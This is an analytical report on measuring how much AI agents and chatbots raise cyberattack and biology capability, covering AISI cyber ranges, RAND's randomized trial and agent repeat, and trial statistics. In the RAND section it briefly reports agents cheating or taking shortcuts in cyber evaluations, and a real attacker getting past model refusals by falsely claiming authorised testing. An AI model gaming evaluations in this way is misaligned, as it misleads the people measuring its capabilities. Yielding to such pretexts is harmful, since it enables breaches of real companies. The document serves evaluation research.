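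The speed results are less clear. AI teams were 43% faster by median solving time overall and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved anything. The two measures could differ if AI teams solved more of the long challenges, but the published figures do not show whether they did.

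Teams chose whether to use AI. A team that enters with a working agent has already shown some technical skill and commitment, so it might have done better than average without the agent. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives evidence for this from a different contest in 2026. Of the 54 teams with agent accounts, 33 finished in the top 100 and 17 in the top 25, yet agents submitted only 4.2% of all correct answers. Hack The Box says the association between having an agent account and ranking higher does not prove that agents caused the stronger results. The company also sells training in the skills its reports recommend.

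In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents working alone on the same 17 new challenges as teams at a smaller contest, a 24-hour university event. The best agent would have come second, using $96 of AI services. However, it was the best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, and many of its opponents were beginners. Of the 41 people who took part in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest.

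Those participants also had an AI assistant, so they were not an AI-free baseline. Tang and colleagues found that people's poor instructions often limited the assistant, while the agents could direct themselves. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a similar difference between chatbots and agents.

### The UK's 32-step attack

CTF challenges mostly test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database.

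The attack has 32 steps, including finding machines, stealing passwords, moving between systems and working out what an unfamiliar program does. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agents had Kali Linux and some other hacking tools. This gave them much of a human tester's equipment, but AISI compared them with an estimate of human performance, not with human testers working on the range.

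AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* puts the time a human would need for the attack at 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a research paper on the same range, puts it at 14. Both figures are estimates, so "a 20-hour attack" describes expected difficulty, not a measured human time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, for a separate collection of shorter tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest.

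Counting steps can also be misleading because some take much longer than others. The paper's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours a person was estimated to need, or 43%. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

Agents got further when they could use more computing power, which AISI measures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of steps. It found no point at which the gains stopped, and the operator needed more money but no extra skill to achieve them.

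The table shows how quickly the results changed. AISI published the GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 results in early 2026 and the others that spring.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
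| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of two completions in ten. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these small differences, and even the rise from three to six completions, could be chance. The change from no completions to several, along with the higher average, is much stronger evidence of improvement.

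According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. Twenty hours of a tester's time would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. If a model cost $85 per run and succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost about $280. That is still well below the tester's $1,200, but the comparison depends on the 20-hour estimate and assumes failed attempts have no other consequences.

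By mid-2026 The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the strongest models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. GLM-5.2, an open model, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had less than seven months earlier. A rolling baseline would therefore have risen substantially within a year.

### A network with better security

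AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder range, Zero Energy, whose designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Every completed run with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, but no run with the older GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The range represents a company with separate corporate, management and research systems. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

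This is the best evidence so far that an agent can adapt as a human attacker does. Caldera, the pre-AI tool that chains prepared actions together, would have stopped once those actions ran out. But the result does not show that the models match a red team. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff responding to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows defence against password theft because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network, which gave them an easier start than AISI had intended.

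Zero Energy also differed from a real company in having no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that many organisations keep. Some of these differences helped the agents, but others may have made the attack harder, since forgotten systems are often the easiest way in. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Noise without consequences

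Most of these tests did not penalize agents for actions that defenders might notice, even though an agent can try hundreds of things in the time a person takes to try a few. If each action on a defended network had a 1% chance of alerting someone (an invented figure), a careful tester who needed 40 actions would go unnoticed 67% of the time, while an agent that took 400 would go unnoticed less than 2% of the time. A test on an undefended network would give both full marks.

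Some evidence suggests that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests the security firm ran with OpenAI. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success at evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. On a harder set using real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

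Testers also choose the target in advance and give the agent permission to attack it, whereas a criminal has to find a worthwhile victim first. Most of the AISI results assume the attacker already has network access. These conditions make the agents look stronger than they would be in practice. Limited token budgets, simple scaffolds and the lack of a human to correct an agent when it gets stuck make them look weaker.

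### What "equal to a red team" would have to mean

None of the studies above met all the conditions for a fair test. Such a test would give a red team and an agent the same goal, starting access and tools on copies of the same defended network. The defenders would not know when to expect an attack or which attacker they were facing. Each side would make enough attempts, on enough different networks, that one lucky success would not decide the result.

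| Measure | What to record | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Time to reach the goal, plus people's time spent supervising | An estimated 14 to 20 human hours for The Last Ones |
| Money | Total spending per success, including failed attempts | $59 an hour for the better ARTEMIS, against about $60 for a salaried tester |
| Stealth | Share of attempts that reach the goal before anyone notices | 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks for GPT-6 Astra |
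| Success rate | Share of attempts that reach the goal on defended networks | 6 of 10 on The Last Ones, without defenders |

These measures can favor different options. Suppose a red team costs $80,000 and succeeds against 80% of companies, while an agent costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds against 5% (all figures except the $80,000 used earlier are invented). An attacker targeting one particular company would do better with the red team, especially if a failed attempt by the agent would alert the defenders. A criminal who will accept any victim would do better with the agent, because $100,000 buys an average of one successful break-in with the red team and five with the agent. A halt trigger that required the agent to match the red team's success rate would not fire in either case.

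## A randomized trial of AI help for human attackers, and its repeat with AI agents

Few of the tests above show how much better a person attacks with AI than without it. Hack The Box's contest came closest, but its teams chose whether to use AI. A randomized trial avoids that problem, because keen or talented people are equally likely to end up in either group. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 157 participants, half of whom could use AI.

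### What the participants did

The participants came from different skill tiers, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, which RAND had divided into a series of questions. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The AI group could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to RAND's follow-up study, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. With a chatbot, the person still carries out the attack. A novice might paste in the results of a port scan, ask what to try next, run the suggested command and paste back the error message.

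The control group had no AI, but RAND's summary of the trial does not list the tools the group did have, and the baseline depends on them. If the group had web search, Metasploit and its tutorials, the difference between the groups measures what a chatbot adds to older tools. If it had no search engine, part of the difference comes from the AI group's ability to look things up.

That part could be large. Verdict's *AI can enhance capabilities of novice hackers, UK's AI Safety Institute finds* reports that, in AISI's first research on the question, language models worked faster than web searches but often gave users broadly the same level of information. Some biology studies explicitly use internet access as the baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), for example, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet.

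### What AI added

AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant, meaning that differences of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

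AI may have made a difference even if the result isn't statistically significant. Suppose that 19 of 39 novices with AI finished the easiest chain and 12 of 39 without it did (invented figures, with a gap of 18 percentage points). The 95% confidence interval for the true gap would run from about −3 to 39 points. Those results would be compatible both with AI having no effect and with AI more than doubling the completion rate.

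Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps less skilled people most. The evidence for this is even weaker, because the difference between 18 and 5 points combines the random error of four groups. The task could also have been too easy for the technical participants. If 90% of them would have finished without AI, AI could add at most 10 points. Help Net Security reports that the advantage from AI shrank as skill rose in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, but most of that shrinkage disappears when teams that solved nothing are excluded.

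Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished. Suppose two novices would take four and six hours without AI and two and three hours with it, and a third could finish only with AI, in seven hours. The average time would fall only from five hours to four, although AI made the first two novices twice as fast. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the finishers are no longer a random sample.

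Refusals also reduced the help people got. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the models with their safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would use them. This makes it more suitable for deciding whether to sell access to a model than for deciding whether to keep training one, since someone who steals the weights could remove the safeguards.

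### How a floor effect hides uplift

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero, with or without help. If an attack chain requires a skill of 80 on some scale, and AI raises a novice's skill from 30 to 60, the novice fails either way, so the test shows no uplift even though AI has doubled the novice's skill. On a chain that requires 50, the same help would let the novice succeed.

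The harder chains in RAND's trial probably hid some uplift in this way, and the small sample made uplift even harder to detect. If AI raised the true completion rate from 0.1% to 2%, only one or two of the roughly 78 people with AI would finish on average, which researchers could not distinguish from luck. The same change could matter a great deal outside the trial, where the number of successes among 10,000 would-be attackers would rise from 10 to 200.

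Scoring each step separately reduces the problem, because it can show that AI helped people get further even if they never finished. RAND could see some of this progress because its chains consisted of separate questions. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future tests focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

### Help with starting and help with execution

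AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a gain in some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task.

The two kinds of help can have similar effects on a beginner and very different effects on an experienced attacker. The table below uses invented figures for an attack with five steps. The novice passes the first step 40% of the time and the experienced attacker 95% of the time. For simplicity, both pass each later step 70% of the time. Onboarding help raises the pass rate on the first step to 80% for the novice and 100% for the experienced attacker. Help with execution, in this example, affects only the later steps and raises the pass rate on each to 85%.

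| Attacker | Completes the attack without AI | With onboarding help | With help on later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 19% | 21% |
| Experienced attacker | 23% | 24% | 50% |

Onboarding help mainly creates new attackers, while help with later steps also makes existing attackers more dangerous. A test that includes only novices and measures only whether they finish would give nearly the same result for both kinds of help.

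Some of the gain from help with getting started may not carry over to criminals. A trial participant who is stuck on the first question may give up, but someone who hopes to extort $50,000 has another reason to continue. Anthropic reviewed 832 banned accounts and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. People who were already attacking real targets may have needed less help getting started than RAND's novices did.

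### The repeat with Claude Code

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a repeat in which AI agents attempted the same challenges. The agents were Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. They solved each challenge in under an hour, and the AI services for the whole set cost less than $20.

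The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The only human help RAND describes was with hung processes, so refusals seem to have caused little trouble. The low total cost also suggests that few long, failed attempts lay behind the successes. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) point out in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of security agents commonly allow generous computing budgets, but nearly any attacker could afford this test's budget.

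RAND concludes that people with no hacking expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. That is plausible, but the repeat did not test it, because RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process, whereas a beginner might have kept waiting or given up.

The agents' results were not fully independent either. One model used progress that another had already made on a target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a danger in itself, since a company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could make the next one easier. Retrieving a hidden string also does not by itself prove that an agent carried out the intended attack, because the agent may have taken a shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

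### New models or a new way of using them

RAND changed two things at once. The models were newer, and they carried out the attacks themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's two studies cover only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Person attacks, with a chatbot's advice | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Models available in August 2025 | Harder chains almost never completed | Not tested |
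| Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Every challenge solved |

The newer models probably explain only part of the difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, that measures tasks by how long they take human experts. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. On that trend, the best models six months earlier, in August 2025, should have managed tasks of about an hour and a half when run as agents.

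One doubling seems unlikely to turn near-universal failure into complete success, so an agent built on a 2025 model might have solved some of the harder chains while RAND's participants were still failing at them. If so, even when the trial began, its null result applied only to people using AI as a chatbot. Running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges would be a cheap way to find out.

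The choice of model still matters. In earlier tests on simulated networks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 outperformed the smaller Haiku 3.5 when neither had a special attack toolkit.

### Helping a person and replacing one

The repeat had no participants to assign to groups, so it was not a randomized comparison. This hardly matters for judging whether the agents did better than the people had. Randomization protects against hidden differences between groups, and it is hard to think of a difference that would explain why nearly everyone failed in eight hours at something an agent did in one hour. But the repeat can't show how well people would do with an agent.

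How much a chatbot helps depends heavily on the user, who has to ask a sensible question, understand the answer and act on it. An agent that can complete an attack alone gives every user roughly the same chance of success. To use invented figures, it might raise a beginner's chance from 0% to 90% and an expert's from 85% to 90%.

Beginners without AI score so close to zero that the uplift is practically the agent's own success rate. The control group then measures how hard the attack is for an unaided person, but doesn't help show how well people and AI work together. For experts, the agent's main benefit may be the ability to attack many targets at once, which a completion rate does not capture.

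The TechInformed account of the International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly distinguishes AI that assists with steps of an attack from AI that executes the whole attack. According to the report, AI systems could not yet reliably execute long, multi-stage attacks without people. Agents have since completed AISI's Zero Energy range by themselves.

A person working with an agent could do worse or better than the agent alone. Tang and colleagues found that people often held their AI assistant back by giving it poor instructions. Help Net Security reports that AISI thought its Zero Energy results could have been better if a person had steered the agents, but AISI did not test this.

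*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) has a design that falls between those of RAND's two studies. One inexperienced person attempted a reconstructed hacking contest with an agent framework, and the researchers compared the result with those of 29 earlier competitors. With only one participant, the study can't separate the agent's effect from that person's own ability. A better test would randomly assign novices to use an agent, a chatbot or conventional tools alone.

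At least one real attacker has already worked this way. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave his agents vague instructions such as "recon this" and left most of the technical work to them. He got past most refusals by claiming to be doing authorised testing or research.

### How quickly a null result goes out of date

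RAND's trial, published in May 2026, would have given a regulator little reason to halt AI training, but the models it tested were about nine months old by then, and Opus 4.6 was already publicly available. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length nearly quadruples in nine months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and two models released after February exceeded even the faster trend.

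Trials are hard to run fast enough to keep pace with new AI releases. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports that a large biology trial took a team of four more than a year, although it thinks later ones could be quicker. A halt trigger that relies on a trial therefore needs an expiry date for null results and a record of whether people used the AI as a chatbot or an agent. Between trials, a regulator could rerun the same tasks with new agents after every major release, since RAND's cost was under $20.

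RAND's own challenges are no longer much use for that purpose, because a newer model cannot do better than solve them all. This ceiling effect hides further progress, just as the floor effect hid uplift in the trial. RAND recommends adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. That would make the tests harder and more realistic, but also much more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

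The baseline is also rising as openly available models improve. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 narrow cyber tasks. Users can easily bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. If it can also solve RAND's challenges, any newer model would provide about zero uplift on them when measured against a rolling baseline. That would happen within months of a trial in which people could hardly complete the harder challenges.

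## Whether added AI capability is harder to show in cyber than in biology

The cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues has a close counterpart in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had AI, and they were no more likely to finish than the rest. The cyber trial was almost the same size, used models of a similar age and found no clear effect on completed attacks. Yet policy often treats the two subjects differently. The IDAIS red line on weapons, for example, depends on whether AI adds substantially to what people can already do, while its line on cyberattacks does not. One possible justification is that AI's added effect is harder to show in cyber, but whether that is true depends on what "added effect" means.

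### Three meanings of uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations define uplift in conflicting ways. A RAND paper defines it as any gain in human performance from access to AI, AISI applies it to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

The word also covers three different claims: that people with AI do better on tasks, that they complete more attacks, and that their victims suffer more harm. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt an attack with five steps, and AI raises their chance of passing each step from 50% to 60% (all figures invented). Task performance improves by 10 percentage points, and completed attacks rise from about 31 to 78. If defenders use the same AI to cut the average damage per completed attack from $1 million to $400,000,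 total harm stays at about $31 million.

### Why uplift may be harder to show in cyber

A novice hacker starts with much more help than a novice in a laboratory. Metasploit runs a finished exploit on command, but no free program will carry out a laboratory procedure. A strong baseline leaves less for AI to add, and smaller gains take larger trials to detect. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate to 20%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need about 37 people in each group if 1% of novices succeeded without AI, but about 900 if 15% already succeeded with free tools.

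Attackers who lack skill can also hire one of the many people who know how to hack, buy stolen passwords, or rent ransomware for a share of the proceeds. A trial in which novices work alone leaves this market out of the baseline. If a contractor would break into a company for $5,000 and AI does it for $500 (invented prices), AI saves a novice with money $4,500, but the trial result would look like a new ability.

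Defenders use AI too, and RAND points out that tests of offence alone omit this. AI's effects on offence and defence may not cancel out. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI's technical weaknesses favour attackers, especially those who tolerate collateral damage, because failures harm attackers less than they harm defenders.

Finally, real attacks are so frequent that AI's effect on their number is hard to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 serious break-ins in a normal year, and that the number usually varies by up to 1,000 in either direction as new flaws appear and police close down gangs. If AI added 500, the total could still be within the usual range.

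### Why uplift may be easier to show in cyber

A computer can check whether a cyberattack worked by testing whether it retrieved a hidden string. In biology, researchers often have to ask experts whether a written plan would work. For a large study of attack plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 technical experts and 32 specialists in how attackers operate. Each plan received four to six ratings, with extra raters added when the others disagreed strongly. The researchers could not test whether the ratings were right, because they could not carry out the plans.

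Cyber researchers can legally run a real exploit against a copy of a real system. Biologists have to use harmless stand-ins, whose results may not carry over to the dangerous task. A cyber range without defenders is also a stand-in, though it is much closer to the real task. For both fields, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on a stand-in should explain at least a quarter of the variation in scores on similar tasks before anyone extends the result further.

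The biggest practical difference is probably the time and money a study takes. Participants in the laboratory trial attended about 37 four-hour sessions on average, or more than 22,000 hours of laboratory time in total. RAND later ran AI agents on every challenge from its cyber trial for less than $20. Tang and colleagues paid the participants in their hacking contest $10 each. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released over 18 months, on the same two cyber ranges, a comparison that would take years with people in a laboratory.

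The expense of biology studies also affects who takes part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says that practical limits can lead companies to use small samples, their own employees or only people with security clearance. Employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than many likely attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that staff in a physical laboratory also have to watch participants directly, to collect data and to keep them safe.

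An AI agent can run an entire cyberattack by itself, so a cyber test doesn't always need human participants. In biology, a language model needs a person or a robot to do the physical lab work. Biology also has very few real events to study. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 plots in which someone apparently intended to release a biological agent. Of these, 23 led to the agent's use, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Cyber has far more attacks to study, even if AI's part in them is unclear.

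### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 153 novices, who had little or no laboratory experience and received safety training but no technical instruction. Everyone could search the web, watch videos and read forums, so the baseline is clearer than in the published summary of the cyber trial. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the null result than they are in the cyber trial.

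The main outcome was whether people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Completion rates were higher in the AI group than in the control group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group. To combine the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the AI models of the time probably did not triple the chance of success.

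One common explanation for the low success rates is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers another explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) also argues that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI, many more than the researchers had expected. But the reanalysis only shows that the advice has improved. Finding out whether novices would now succeed more often would require repeating the trial.

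### Computer-based tasks and earlier studies

The benefit is much clearer for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some worked with several mid-2025 models, others worked with the internet alone, and ten alternated between the two.

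The headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. An accuracy of 5% means one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, or odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is close to the reported figure given the rounding. The distinction matters more when the starting accuracy is higher. From 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy.

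Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the long virology task, the closest of the eight to a complete project, novices with AI did no better than the control group, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone averaged 49% and novices with AI averaged 25%.

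Gupta and colleagues list earlier human studies, including several by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and add their own, run for Amazon. In that study, 527 participants with limited training, 139 of them in biology, wrote attack plans using a pre-release model, internet search, or one and then the other. The biology results in the table come from Gupta and colleagues' list unless the text above describes them.

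| Study | Type of work | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers | 100 | At most a mild gain, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Laboratory | 8 | No evidence of a gain |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Laboratory | 10 | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people |
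| Anthropic, 2025 | Controlled planning trial | 8 to 10 per group | Scores 1.7 and 2.5 times as high, depending on the model |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 | No gain in completion, better progress |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based tasks | 57 | Accuracy from about 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans | 139 in biology | No material gain |

Many of these studies could have detected only a very large effect. With five people in each group, a difference in success rates is statistically significant at the usual level only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. Gupta and colleagues had many more participants but used a strict rule. They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A model that helped only with new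 plans would not have met that standard.

### What a trial with 77 people in each group can detect

In the laboratory trial and on the harder parts of the cyber trial, few people succeeded with or without AI. This makes null results hard to interpret. Suppose that 6% of the control group succeeds and that each group has *n* people. The smallest gap that a trial can detect reliably is approximately:

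**2.8 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]**

Here *p*₁ is the true success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the true rate with it. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the conventional 80% power (the trial's chance of detecting a real effect).

With *n* = 77, *p*₁ = 0.06 and *p*₂ = 0.21, the square root is 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 15 points, the gap between 6% and 21%. AI would therefore have to raise the success rate from 6% to about 21%, or from about 5 people to 16, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table uses the same approximation for other effects.

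| True success rate with AI | Multiple of the 6% baseline | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 26% |
| 18% | 3 | 64% |
| 21% | 3.5 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 98% |

A trial of this size would miss a doubling about three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group and, at the laboratory trial's attendance rate, over 100,000 hours of work.

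Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial with about 75 people per group would have detected that difference 90% of the time. The estimated ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the control group's rate of 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be between 1.6% and 17%. The result is good evidence against a fivefold increase but little evidence for or against a doubling.

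The floor effect makes this problem worse on the harder cyber chains, which almost nobody completed. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a warning of a new capability. In a small trial, that warning could be false. If the true success rate without AI were 2%, a control group of 78 would have a 21% chance of no successes.

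The easiest cyber chain avoids this floor, but splitting participants by skill leaves smaller groups. With 39 novices in each group and 31% succeeding without AI, as in the earlier invented example for this trial, AI would have to raise the success rate by about 30 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The trial would fail to detect a real gain of 18 points about 60% of the time.

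A statistically insignificant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety in either field. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If a regulator would accept any increase smaller than a doubling, the laboratory trial fails this test because its interval extends to 2.62.

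How much statistical power to require depends on whether a missed effect or a false alarm is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold gain, because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. With 77 people in each group, the stricter level would raise the smallest reliably detectable success rate from 21% to about 27%. It suits adding a finding to the scientific literature, but a halt trigger that required it would miss more real effects.

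### Where the evidence is stronger, and for which models

The trials do not support a general claim that uplift is harder to show in cyber than in biology. The table separates the three meanings of "uplift" and shows whether researchers have tested models released in 2026.

| Claim | Evidence in cyber | Evidence in biology | Stronger in | Newer models tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better task performance by people | Contest results, but teams chose whether to use AI | A clear gain on computer-based tasks in a controlled study | Biology | Cyber: mostly agents working alone. Biology: benchmarks and a small planning trial |
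| More completed attacks | Agents finish chains that people with chatbots could not | No gain in completing stand-in tasks | Cyber | Cyber: yes, as agents. Biology: apparently no published laboratory trial |
| More harm | Many attacks, with AI's contribution unclear | Almost no events to compare | Neither; cyber has more data | Trials in neither field measure this |

Strong existing tools probably matter less for novices than the argument about cyber suggests. Almost nobody in the cyber trial's control group completed the harder chains, so AI had plenty of room to help, whether or not the group had Metasploit. Free tools and hired experts are a much stronger baseline for skilled or well-funded attackers, but neither trial tested such attackers.

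Separating digital from physical work may be more useful than separating cyber from biology. On computer-based biology tasks, models working alone often did better than novices who had their help, so researchers can test much of that work by running the models themselves, as they do in cyber. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Biology is slow to test because of the laboratory work. A cyberattack that depends on deceiving an employee or entering a building would raise similar difficulties, and most cyber tests leave such attacks out.

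New cyber results tend to be published soon after a model is released. Digital Watch reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow cyber tasks and that the model passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. These results are for models alone, not for people using them.

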